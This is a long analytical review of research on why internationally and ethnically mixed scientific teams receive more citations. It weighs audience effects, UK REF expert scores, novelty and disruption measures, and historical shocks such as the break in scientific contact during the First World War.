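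On average, 3.2% of these American papers cited the article in question. Articles from China were less likely to be cited, by 28% of that average. Qiu and colleagues found no significant disadvantage for the other five countries they tested, or for 40 chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China. The result for those chemists counts against ethnic prejudice as the explanation. Training in the United States more than halved the gap for chemists working in China, and American papers by authors with Chinese names showed no clear gap. Qiu and colleagues think American researchers are probably just less aware of work from China.

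Their method refines one by Gomez and colleagues (2022), who compared citation flows between countries with the similarity of the countries' research texts. According to Qiu and colleagues, that work documented unequal citation flows between leading scientific countries and those on the periphery. But two countries may study similar subjects without producing equally good research, so similarity of text alone does not show that a difference in citations is undeserved. The chemistry study comes closer to showing this by also matching articles on citations.

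But that matching, like the third-country test, assumes that citations from outside the United States measure quality. One objection that Qiu and colleagues considered is that researchers in other countries may follow American citations, so that Chinese articles lose citations in those countries too. A Chinese article with as many non-American citations as its match would then probably be better than the match, and the true gap would be larger than 28%. The same process would make the third-country test too favourable to international papers, because extra citations from a partner country would lead to more from elsewhere.

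The other objection is that Chinese researchers living in third countries may cite work from China more than its quality warrants. Removing the citations that probably came from them made little difference to the estimates.

If a lack of awareness causes the gap, an American coauthor should help to close it. Qiu and colleagues found no significant benefit from American coauthors, either for Chinese articles or in general, but the estimate is imprecise. An American first or corresponding author was associated with a 1.1 percentage point rise in the probability of a citation, with a standard error of 1.1. The average probability is 3.2%, so this result is consistent with anything from no benefit to a doubling.

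The regression also controls separately for whether the American paper had an author who had worked with the chemist before, which raised the probability of a citation by 5 percentage points. This control removes part of the audience effect, because former collaborators are among the readers a foreign partner might bring. Their citations are good evidence that personal contacts matter, since the regression compares papers on similarly related topics.

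Researchers who move abroad provide another test, because their address changes while their ability presumably stays much the same. Wu and colleagues identified 8,179 researchers who moved between countries once, and matched them on first year of publication, country, earlier output and topic with researchers who did not move. After moving, the researchers wrote mainly with people in their new country, but where their citations came from changed much less. Most citations came from third countries both before and after the move. Slightly more came from the old country than from the new one before the move, and slightly fewer afterwards.

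This suggests that an address has only a modest effect on who cites a researcher. But moving differs from adding a foreign coauthor, because people who move keep their old contacts and have to build up new ones, whereas an established partner already has readers. The test is also better evidence about home audiences than about prestige, because its averages pool moves in every direction. The United States was the most common country of both origin and destination, so if an American address brought extra prestige, the gains of those who arrived would partly offset the losses of those who left.

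These results make it unlikely that the audience effect explains the whole advantage of international papers. They don't show how much of the third-country advantage comes from better research, since prestige, topic and selection could all contribute. A more convincing test would match international and domestic papers by topic, team size and the authors' earlier third-country citations, and would compare partners from prestigious and less prestigious countries.

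### The audiences of ethnically mixed teams

Ethnically mixed teams could gain extra citations through more original work or through a wider readership. *The link between ethnic diversity and scientific impact* tested both explanations in nanoscience, ecology and information science. Ethnic diversity had a weak positive association with citations in all three fields, and the association became weaker after controlling for the number and size of the authors' countries. The indirect association through a more diverse audience was substantially stronger than the one through novelty, and much stronger than the remaining direct association.

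The study used a path model, which divides an association into parts. If $a_1$ is the association of ethnic diversity with novelty and $b_1$ is the association of novelty with citations, the path through novelty is their product. With $a_2$ and $b_2$ for audience diversity and $c$ for the direct association, the total is

$$c + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

Suppose that a one-unit rise in ethnic diversity is associated with a 0.2-unit rise in audience diversity, and that a one-unit rise in audience diversity is associated with 10 more citations. A one-unit rise in ethnic diversity is then associated with 2 more citations (0.2 × 10) through audience diversity.

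This is a causal effect only if nothing outside the model influences both variables in any link. Research quality is an obvious concern, because better work can attract both more citations and a more varied readership. If the best laboratories also have the most mixed teams, the estimated effect of the audience path will include citations that are due to the quality of their work.

The model also assumes that a diverse audience leads to citations and not the other way round. A measure based on the citing papers can easily violate this assumption. Imagine that citing authors come at random from ten equally common ethnic groups. On the diversity index that AlShebli and colleagues used for authors, the expected score for citing authors is

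$$0.9\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

for a paper with $n$ citations, counting one author for each. It is 0.45 with two citations and 0.86 with twenty. More citations therefore produce a more diverse audience even if every paper appeals equally to all ten groups. Novelty scores have no such built-in link, because a paper's reference list is fixed before anyone cites it, so a comparison between the two paths would favour the audience.

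The association between ethnic diversity and citations was stronger in the short term than in the long term, as one would expect if the authors' contacts notice a paper first and other researchers find it later. But the home country effect in Wang and colleagues' international data grew over time, so ethnically mixed and international teams may reach their extra readers in different ways.

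## Expert ratings of quality

Expert ratings test the audience effect more directly than citations from third countries do. An assessor gives a paper one score however many people know its authors, so international papers that are merely better known should score no higher than domestic ones. The largest set of these scores comes from the REF, which the UK's funding bodies use to distribute about £14 billion of research money over seven years.

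### How the REF scores articles

For the 2021 REF, universities submitted work in 34 fields, grouped under four main panels. Each academic could submit up to five outputs, such as articles, books or performances. Outputs counted for 60% of the result, according to the University of Oxford's *REF 2021 Guidance and Framework*. At least two assessors, usually senior UK academics, scored each output independently, agreed on a joint score and then discussed it with the rest of their panel.

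The official criteria in REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the 'Panel criteria and working methods'* (2020) define originality as how far a work makes an important and innovative contribution to knowledge, and significance as how far it has influenced, or could influence, scholarship, policy or practice. Rigour covers intellectual coherence and the soundness of the methods. Assessors combine all three in one score: 4* for world-leading work, 3* for internationally excellent work, 2* for work of internationally recognised quality and 1* for work of nationally recognised quality. These labels describe standards, so a foreign coauthor doesn't make an article "international" in this sense. A 4* article earns its university four times as much as a 3* article, and lower scores earn nothing.

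Each article has only one score, so the data can't show whether it did well for its originality, which varied knowledge should raise, or for its rigour, which a bigger budget could also raise. The scores aren't completely independent of citations, because significance includes influence a work has already had, which partly depends on how many people have read it. In 11 of the 34 fields, assessors who couldn't agree were also allowed to consult citation data. The scores could therefore reflect some of the audience effect, though probably not much of it.

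### International articles in the REF

In their study of international papers, Thelwall and colleagues obtained provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles from 2014 to 2020. They kept only articles with at least one UK author, and asked whether those that also had an author abroad scored higher than other articles with the same number of authors. Their model, an ordinal logistic regression, treats the four scores as ordered but not as equally spaced. For each boundary $k$ between scores, it can be written as

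$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score} \ge k)}{P(\text{score} < k)} = \alpha_k + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 \ln n$$

where $I$ is 1 if any author works outside the UK and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of authors.

The fraction on the left is the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of domestic articles score 4*, their odds of a 4* are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 would give comparable international articles odds of 1, so 50% of them would score 4*. The model applies the same ratio at every boundary. If 80% of domestic articles score at least 3*, their odds of doing so are 4. The odds for comparable international articles would then be 6, so about 86% of them would score at least 3*.

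The odds ratio for international articles, $e^{\beta_1}$, was above 1 in 27 of the 34 fields and in all four main panels. The advantage was statistically significant in 15 fields. If foreign authors made no difference and the fields were independent, the chance of 27 or more fields showing an advantage would be about 1 in 2,400. A pure audience effect does not easily explain this result.

The advantage was largest in economics and business, even though larger teams there tended to score lower. In public health, the allied health professions and agriculture, larger teams scored much higher but a foreign author made almost no difference. In engineering, international articles scored slightly lower than domestic ones. Since Lancho-Barrantes and colleagues had found some of the largest citation gains in engineering, the audience effect may matter more there than elsewhere. Thelwall and colleagues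 suggest another explanation, that many of the UK's international engineering projects aim at overseas development, such as new building materials for poor regions, and assessors may not have valued this work. International articles also scored lower in the field that combines communication, media and library studies, but the paper by Thelwall and colleagues contradicts itself on whether that result is significant.

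The analysis of the 2014 assessment found an advantage in far fewer fields, but it is weaker evidence. The published version of the newer study lists three such fields (its preprint said four), which are clinical medicine, earth and environmental sciences, and computer science. The 32 predictors in the 2014 analysis included the number of countries on each article, so it tested whether a foreign author made a difference among articles with the same number of countries, which left almost nothing to compare.

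### Scores by partner country

To compare partners, Thelwall and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no variable with each country's share of the authors. An article by seven people in the UK and three in Kenya counts as 30% Kenyan. The odds ratio for a country then describes a change from a share of 0 to a share of 1, which can't happen because every article has a UK author. In the health and life sciences, Israel's odds ratio was 3.9. For a share $s$, the odds are multiplied by

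$$3.9^{s}$$

which is 1.97 for an article that is half Israeli and 1.41 for one that is a quarter Israeli. Thelwall and colleagues multiply 3.9 by a half instead and get 1.95, which is nearly right only by coincidence. The same method would give 0.98 for a quarter share and turn an advantage into a disadvantage.

Coauthors from most rich countries were associated with higher scores than UK-only work, and coauthors from many poorer countries with lower scores. The preprint by Thelwall and colleagues gives simple averages for the health and life sciences, not adjusted for team size. Articles with authors in Iceland averaged 0.46 stars higher than UK-only articles, and articles with authors in Malaysia averaged 0.42 stars lower. Articles with Chinese authors also had a higher average, but the difference almost vanished in the regression, perhaps because many of these articles also had American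 authors. For some countries, the direction of the association depended on the field. Spanish coauthors, for example, were associated with higher scores in the social sciences but lower scores in the physical sciences and engineering.

The table shows how closely the countries' regression results correlated with three national characteristics. Research spending is total spending on research and development as a share of GDP, and human development is a United Nations index of health, education and living standards.

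| Main panel | Citation impact | Research spending | Human development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social sciences | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Thelwall and colleagues emphasise higher correlations for research spending, up to 0.89, obtained by including only countries with statistically significant results. This removes most countries near the middle and keeps the extremes, which tends to raise a correlation. They conclude that a partner's research spending matters more than its citation impact, and the table supports them. It gives less support to the idea that the money itself matters, because human development correlates as strongly as spending in the physical sciences and slightly more strongly in the social sciences. Countries that spend heavily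 on research also tend to have good schools, high incomes and famous universities.

### Why partners in poorer countries go with lower scores

The joint articles may be weaker. Researchers in poorer countries often have less money, training and support, and many have to write in a second language. They may therefore bring fewer resources to a project, even if they bring knowledge that nobody in the UK has.

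Another possibility is that the projects have other aims. A British group may work with colleagues in Malawi to help them build a laboratory or reach readers abroad, and development funders often set ambitious goals that have little to do with academic merit. The REF can reward such work when it assesses a department's research environment and its impact on society, but it does not give an article a higher star rating because the project trained its authors.

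The assessors may also undervalue research that matters more elsewhere. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease that a British assessor might consider much less important than cancer. They call this the most worrying possibility and say it needs urgent investigation. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) illustrates how much ratings can depend on what assessors are asked, using 1,566 articles with at least one author in Mauritius. When ChatGPT scored the articles for research quality, the health and life sciences averaged 2.97 and the social sciences 2.64. When it scored them for value to Mauritius, the health and life sciences averaged 2.26 and the social sciences 2.59. A language model's scores are no substitute for expert ones, but a human panel that rates only research quality could miss the same difference.

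Assessors may even have marked some articles down for good reason, if they suspected that researchers from a rich country had collected data in a poor one and added a local author for show. The mix of topics could also lower scores. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) notes that experts seem to give lower scores to clinical research with patients, surveys and studies of education. If joint projects with poorer countries include more of these, they will average lower scores even if assessors treat every country alike.

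Experiments show that a country's name alone can change a rating. CU Anschutz's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations* describes one in which clinicians read abstracts that researchers attributed either to Harvard or Freiburg or to universities in Ethiopia and Malawi. The clinicians tended to rate the same abstract as less relevant when it seemed to come from Africa. The largest gap was 25%, for a trial of a cholesterol drug. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* covers a randomised trial that the journal *Functional Ecology* ran with real submissions. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or in countries with better English, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*.

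REF assessors also see names and addresses, but they read whole articles and have to defend their scores to colleagues, so they may be less easily swayed than clinicians reading only an abstract. If this bias lowers the scores of articles with a coauthor in Malawi, it may also raise the scores of those with a coauthor at Harvard. UK researchers coauthor far more often with researchers in rich countries than in poor ones. Thelwall and colleagues attribute the overall international advantage to this imbalance, so part of the advantage could be due to prestige.

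The same worry applies to well-known authors. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the conference began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Assessors could score REF articles again without names or addresses to test for both kinds of bias. That would not show whether they undervalue research on dengue, which would require assessors from the countries concerned.

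### Larger teams, more citations and higher scores

In *Why are coauthored academic articles more cited*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) examined how the number of authors, wherever they worked, related to expert scores and citations for 122,331 articles from the same assessment. Articles with more authors had more citations in all 34 fields. They also had higher expert scores in the health, life and physical sciences, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation with scores was weak or absent in engineering and most social sciences, and close to zero in the arts and humanities.

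In art and design, articles by a single author had the fewest citations but scored clearly higher for quality than articles by two to six authors. Something other than quality must explain why the coauthored articles were cited more. The obvious explanations are the audience effect and self-citation, though teams may also choose topics that attract more citations. In mathematics and computer science, articles by larger teams scored higher, but the relationship was very weak.

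In most of the sciences, each additional author brought a smaller gain in expert score than the one before, while citations rose roughly linearly. Thelwall and colleagues read this as a sign of the audience effect, because a fiftieth author adds little to the quality of the research but may still bring new readers. Some of this difference could also come from the scoring system. Average scores have to level off because no article can score above 4*, whereas citations have no maximum.

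The study of international papers found a similar pattern. In its model of partner countries, doubling the number of authors raised the odds of a higher score by about 68% in the health and life sciences, 21% in the physical sciences and engineering, 16% in the social sciences and 10% in the arts and humanities.

An older Italian study by Franceschet and Costantini (2010) also found that, in most fields, work with more authors received higher ratings. However, the Italian reviewers had instructions to reward "internationalization", so they may have given credit for the foreign coauthors themselves. The REF's criteria don't mention international collaboration.

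### A much weaker result in biomedicine

Bornmann found almost no relationship between expert ratings and the number of countries on a paper. The ratings came from F1000Prime, a service in which leading biologists and doctors pick papers they consider important and rate them good, very good or exceptional. Among 16,557 papers with at least two ratings, the ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the number of countries and 0.09 with the number of authors. The number of countries explained 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

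Bornmann then tested whether quality could explain the citation advantage. Each additional country was associated with a rise of 1.31 in a paper's field-normalised citations. Among papers with the same rating, the rise was 1.27. If these estimates are taken at face value, quality explains about 3% of the advantage.

This second test adds less than it seems to, because controlling for ratings can change the result only if ratings differ between papers with authors from few countries and those with authors from many. The first test showed that they hardly differ. Errors in the ratings would also make quality look less important than it is. But even if only half the variation in ratings reflected real quality, a perfect measure would have reduced the 1.31 by about 0.08 (6%) instead of 0.04.

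A more serious problem is that the data include only papers that had already impressed at least two experts. The median paper had 3.4 times the average citations for its field and year. If international teams write good papers more often, but their good papers are no better than anyone else's, more of their papers would get into F1000Prime but would receive the same ratings as the rest. Bornmann's data would then show no advantage, even though international papers were better on average.

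Thelwall and colleagues attribute their stronger result partly to fractional country shares, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because their result for 27 fields came from the yes-or-no variable, and they report that using shares instead made little difference. They also suggest, more convincingly, that REF assessors are more uniformly senior, take more care and compare their standards with one another. The figures for team size support this. In the health and life sciences, REF scores rose clearly with the number of authors, while F1000Prime ratings barely rose, so ratings in the two systems seem to differ for collaboration in general, not only for work with foreign partners. The REF also allows credit for a study's scale in these sciences, which favours big teams.

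### Limits of the REF evidence

All the articles in the REF study had a UK author, and nearly all the assessors worked in the UK. The results may apply to countries with similar wealth and citation impact, but they can't show whether, for example, articles by Brazilian researchers get higher ratings when they have a Kenyan coauthor.

Academics also submitted only what they or their universities considered their best work, an average of 2.5 outputs each. This selection can make international work look better than domestic work even when their average quality is the same. Suppose a chemist has written four domestic articles worth 3* each and four international ones, two worth 4* and two worth 2*. Both groups average 3*. If the chemist submits the best four articles, the panel sees two international ones at 4* and two domestic ones at 3*, so international work looks one star better. If international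 projects are riskier than domestic ones, this may explain some of the REF advantage. But if weak articles are more often domestic, leaving them out would make the advantage look too small.

The regressions adjust for team size but not for the authors' earlier records or their funding, so selection could explain part of the advantage, as Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing international and domestic articles by the same author would help to test this. Other researchers can't easily do so with REF scores, because the REF doesn't publish scores for individual articles and required Thelwall and colleagues to delete theirs. Later studies, such as *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), have had to use each department's average score, which doesn't separate international articles from domestic ones.

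## Whether the papers are more novel

REF scores combine originality with rigour and significance, so they can't show whether international teams have more original ideas. Novelty scores measure one kind of originality on its own. They are based on the sources that a paper combines, so a wide readership can't raise them. International papers score slightly lower than domestic ones on the best-known of these measures.

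### Scoring the pairs in a reference list

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) devised the score in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* and applied it to 17.9 million papers. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge, so a paper that cites two journals rarely cited together probably combines ideas in an unusual way.

They first listed every pair of references in each paper, which gives 190 pairs for a paper with 20 references, and noted which two journals each pair came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred in all the papers of that year. To find out how often it would occur by chance, they repeatedly reshuffled the citations between papers, while keeping the number of references in each paper and the number of citations it received. The score for a pair of journals is

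$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{average count after reshuffling}}{\text{standard deviation of the reshuffled counts}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers cite a marine ecology journal and a robotics journal together 40 times in a year. After reshuffling, the pair appears 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Its score is (40 − 100) / 15 = −4, so the pair is unusual. If papers cite two ecology journals together 400 times, with the same average and standard deviation, the score is 20 and the pair is conventional. Real scores can be more extreme. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

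Each paper then gets two scores. The median of its pair scores measures how conventional it is overall, and the 10th percentile measures how novel its more unusual pairs are. A paper counts as novel if its 10th percentile is below zero, and as highly conventional if its median is in the upper half of all papers. A paper can be both novel and highly conventional. For example, if a paper cites six ecology journals and the robotics journal, six of its 21 pairs score −4 and the other 15 score 20, so its 10th percentile is −4 and its median is 20.

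In this example, one reference was enough to make the paper count as novel. In a list of $n$ references, each reference belongs to $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$, which is at least a tenth if the list has 20 or fewer references. A single citation to a distant field can therefore make a paper count as novel, even if the citation is unrelated to the paper's main idea.

Uzzi and colleagues compared the scores with later citations. The table shows the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that were "hits", meaning they ranked in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

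| | Highly conventional | Less conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 9.11% | 5.33% |
| Not novel | 5.82% | 2.05% |

Papers that were both novel and highly conventional had the highest hit rate, but only 6.7% of papers were both. Novel papers had a hit rate about 3.3 percentage points higher than other papers at the same level of conventionality, and highly conventional papers had one about 3.8 points higher than others at the same level of novelty. Some of this may reflect differences between fields. Boyack and Klavans (2014) reproduced the general pattern with Scopus data, but found a weaker link between the scores and citations after accounting for discipline.

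Uzzi and colleagues found novel combinations in 36.1% of papers by one author and 49.7% of papers by three or more. International teams tend to be large, so we would expect their papers to be more novel even if working across borders had no effect on novelty.

### International papers score slightly lower

Wagner and colleagues expected international papers to be more novel too. They related these scores to the number of countries on each of about 850,000 papers from 2005, holding constant the paper's field, number of authors and number of references.

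| | Novelty | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional country | −2.47 | +17.77 |
| Each additional author | +0.32 | −1.61 |
| Standard deviation among all papers | 274.8 | 664.8 |

Papers with authors from more countries were less novel and more conventional. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many papers even tiny differences are. Each additional country was associated with a fall in novelty of less than 1% of a standard deviation and a rise in conventionality of less than 3%. In a second model, which classifies papers as either novel or not, the odds of a paper being novel were about 5% lower for each additional country. That would reduce the share of novel papers from 35% to about 34%.

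The result for conventionality is more secure than the result for novelty. It was larger and statistically significant in every year from 2001 to 2004, whereas the novelty result was not significant in 2004. In the Scopus data for 2005, papers with authors from more countries were again less novel and more conventional, though that check didn't adjust for field or team size. Results from the two databases differ for papers that are both novel and highly conventional, the combination with the best hit rate. In the main Web of Science data, the number of countries made no significant difference to the odds of a paper being both rather than neither. In the unadjusted Scopus data, each additional country raised those odds by about 5%.

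Whether a foreign partner lowers novelty depends on what one holds constant. Wagner and colleagues also ran a model that used the logarithms of the numbers of countries and authors, which gives each number its own fixed effect per doubling. Doubling the countries lowered novelty by 4.4 points, while doubling the authors raised it by 7.7. When a laboratory partners with an equally large one abroad, both numbers double, so this model predicts a rise of 3.3 points. The first model predicts a fall of 1.8 points if each laboratory has two authors. Neither change is much more than 1% of a standard deviation, so a laboratory that would otherwise work alone has no reason to expect less novel papers from a foreign partnership.

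Wagner and colleagues attribute the lower novelty mainly to the difficulty of communicating and sharing tacit knowledge across borders. They also suggest that distant collaborators may keep disagreements to themselves and defer to a lead author. They recommend budgeting for frequent in-person meetings and sometimes choosing an alternative to international collaboration for highly exploratory projects.

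The researchers had no data on how the teams communicated. One of their checks is evidence against language as the obstacle, since papers whose authors' countries shared no language were slightly more novel than other papers, by 1.5 points. They also advise against very large teams, except for work with large equipment, although larger teams had higher novelty scores in their data.

They found it puzzling that less creative papers should be cited more, and proposed the audience effect and reputation as explanations. Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026), in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, call this the "Novelty Paradox" and cite a study of China in which international papers were not significantly more novel than domestic ones. On the hit rates found by Uzzi and colleagues, the small loss of novelty from an additional country would reduce a paper's chance of being a hit by about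 0.04 percentage points, and the small gain in conventionality would raise it by about 0.06. These effects nearly cancel out, so the paradox is weaker than it sounds.

Even if international papers had proved clearly more novel, their unusual combinations of journals would explain little of the citation gap. If they were ten percentage points more likely to be novel, their hit rate would be about 0.3 points higher, or 5.3% instead of 5%. The gaps in CSET's data are far larger, such as 16 percentage points for India.

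### Ideas that don't show in the references

Steven Hill, who writes a blog on research policy, responded to these findings in *Novelty and international research collaboration*. He considers them potentially important for policy but notes that journal pairs are a very specific measure of novelty, and that highly original work may not be detectable from its reference list.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, give examples of how this could happen. A breakthrough can come from a new observation, a new instrument or the discovery of a species, none of which requires an unusual combination of sources. They also measured novelty differently, by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair counts for more if the two journals have little in common:

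$$\text{novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs}} (1 - \text{similarity of the two journals})$$

One of their examples is a 2001 paper that showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a treatment for cancer. The paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, only nine of which were new. Uzzi and colleagues' measure could easily miss them, because the 10th percentile falls below zero only if about 86 pairs score below zero.

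The choice between these two measures may not matter much for international papers. Wagner and colleagues report that Jian Wang, one of the three researchers, found similar results using a slightly different measure and papers from 2001. But both measures rely on the journals a paper cites, which may not reflect what a foreign partner knows. A Norwegian and a Brazilian fisheries biologist probably read the same international journals. If one knows cold-water stocks and the other tropical rivers, their joint paper could contain an idea that neither would have had alone, but its references would look like those of any other fisheries paper.

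A null result on this score is therefore evidence only against the claim that international teams combine literatures that other teams keep separate. Their ideas could still be better. The result is also consistent with the higher scores that experts gave international papers in the REF, since a large clinical trial in ten countries can be rigorous and important while citing only the standard medical journals.

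### Countries with and without foreign partners

If foreign partners made a large difference to novelty, countries might rank quite differently for their domestic and international papers. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, allow a rough test. They scored 38 million papers by Uzzi and colleagues' method and compared countries from 1990 onwards, using fractional counting and the ratio

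$$r = \frac{\text{country's share of the world's novel papers}}{\text{country's share of all papers}}$$

A ratio above 1 means a country produces more than its share of novel papers. Ratios for the 38 countries and regions ranged from 0.78 for Russia to 1.15 for Egypt, and most were close to 1.

Ke and colleagues calculated the ratios separately for domestic and international papers from the 2010s and found them similar in most countries. The United States had a ratio of 1.01 for both types of paper, and Brazil had 1.11 for both. India had 1.05 for domestic papers and 1.07 for international ones.

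Each ratio compares a country only with other countries' papers of the same type, so the ratios can't show whether international papers are as novel as domestic ones. If 40% of the world's domestic papers and 30% of its international papers were novel, a country with exactly those rates would have a ratio of 1 for both. The finding is compatible with the lower novelty that Wagner and colleagues found. Some convergence between countries is also automatic, because a joint paper counts towards every partner's ratio. That may be why Russia's ratio was closer to 1 for international papers (0.87) than for domestic ones (0.80).

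The ratios also depend heavily on which subjects a country studies. About 52% of chemistry papers in the 2010s were novel, compared with a much lower share in the social sciences. The United Kingdom had less than its share of papers that were both novel and highly conventional, with a ratio of 0.84 for domestic papers and 0.94 for international ones. Yet in 12 of 16 disciplines, its ratio was above 1. Ke and colleagues did not adjust for discipline when they compared domestic and international papers, so their comparison is weaker evidence about foreign partners than the regressions by Wagner and colleagues, which included that adjustment.

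### Distance and disruptive work

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, measured originality by what happened after publication. They used the disruption index, which is high if later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources. Zhang, Bi and Zhou (2026), in *The golden cage of science*, write it as

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_k$ the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. For example, counts of 8, 4 and 8 give an index of (8 − 4) / 20 = 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

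Disruption, as the index measures it, is quite different from impact. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.014 between disruption and citations among 5.3 million articles.

Lin and colleagues compared 20 million papers by teams in one city with papers by teams spread over several cities. Before adjustments, 28% of papers by local teams had a positive index, compared with 22% when the average distance between coauthors exceeded 600 km. Citations rose with distance. The shares with a positive index were 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for all remote teams after controlling for field, period, team size and other characteristics, and comparing each author only with themselves.

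The adjusted difference is small, but authors' general ability can't explain it, since the same people were less likely to produce disruptive work in remote teams. They may still choose different projects for different partners. The length of reference lists, which is not among the listed controls, could also contribute, because a longer list gives later papers more chances to cite one of the sources, and this lowers the index. But the pattern held with other measures of breakthroughs, including whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept.

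These results apply to international teams only indirectly. A team split between Boston and New York counts as remote, and disruption was lower in remote teams even when everyone worked in the same time zone. So distance seems to be the obstacle, whether or not the team also crosses a border.

Lin and colleagues also examined how teams divided the work, using author contribution statements from 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases in local teams but only 51% in remote ones. Two remote coauthors with similar citation records conceived the research together 33% of the time, but only 23% of the time when one had far more citations than the other. In local teams, such differences hardly mattered. Remote teams were also more likely to combine disciplines, at 35.6% compared with 28.9% for local teams. Remote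 teams seem to have had access to more varied knowledge but to have involved fewer of their members in deciding what to study.

If distance is harmful because it makes half-formed ideas hard to exchange, it should matter less to people who already know each other. *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty* (Fassio, Mattsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17,522 papers coauthored by scientists at the drug company AstraZeneca between 2000 and 2020. The study measured novelty from the papers' wording instead of the journals they cited, and recorded whether the company's researchers and their university partners had previously belonged to the same institution. Such ties were associated with more novel papers in international collaborations but not in domestic ones.

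This is better evidence for the explanation based on communication difficulties than anything in Wagner and colleagues' own data. It also complicates the idea that familiar partners have little left to learn from each other, which was one possible reason for the lower citation scores of papers from pairs of cities that often collaborate. But the researchers may have kept in touch only with the former colleagues whose ideas they found most interesting, in which case selection would explain some of the novelty.

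### Whose new ideas others take up

None of these studies examines whether people from different ethnic backgrounds have different ideas. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, come closer, using about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to identify the scientific concepts in each thesis and counted the pairs that no earlier thesis had linked. One thesis, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". The median thesis introduced four new links, and about half of the new links never appeared in a later thesis.

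Hofstra and colleagues identified students' gender and race from their names. Women and nonwhite students introduced more new links than men and white students, and students introduced more when fewer people in their discipline shared their gender or race. These results don't depend on which journals the students cited, and they fit the idea that people with different backgrounds notice different things.

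Later authors were less likely to take up the new links introduced by women and nonwhite students. The evidence is weaker for race than for gender. The difference between white and nonwhite students was significant only at the 5% level in a sample of about 345,000 theses, which suggests it was small. Uptake also had no clear relationship to the share of students in a discipline who were of the same race.

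Hofstra and colleagues conclude that other researchers discount these students' contributions. But part of the gender difference arises because women more often linked concepts from distant areas, and such links had much lower uptake in general. Some of the new links may also have been less useful, and a count of new combinations doesn't measure usefulness.

Each thesis has a single author, so the study can't show whether a mixed team makes more new links than a uniform one, or whether its members can combine what they know. If mixed teams do make more new links, but other researchers are slow to adopt them, citation counts will understate how original the teams' work is, even while a wider audience raises those counts.

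## Historical shocks and experiments

A war, a new government policy or a cheap airline can change who works with whom for reasons unrelated to how good the researchers are. Studies of such events therefore deal with selection better than matching and regressions do, although no event has changed the mix of research teams and nothing else. Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among researchers exposed to the event and subtracts the change among similar researchers who were not:

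$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{exposed, after}} - Y_{\text{exposed, before}}) - (Y_{\text{others, after}} - Y_{\text{others, before}})$$

If exposed researchers go from 10 papers a year to 7 while the others go from 10 to 9, the estimated effect is a loss of 2 papers a year. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

### The break in scientific contact after 1914

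The First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from colleagues in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, report that a German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

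Scientists on each side cited far less of the other side's recent research, relative to research from home, but their citations to the other side's pre-war research did not fall in this way. Anyone who refused on principle to cite the enemy would have stopped citing both, so most scientists had probably just not seen the new work.

To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, for example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the other side, compared with 6% for American biologists.

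After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, among the most exposed, published 55% fewer papers than if they had relied only on leading research from home. Exposed scientists also introduced fewer new scientific terms. Their estimated chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell to about zero, though only 234 scientists in the sample had written such a paper.

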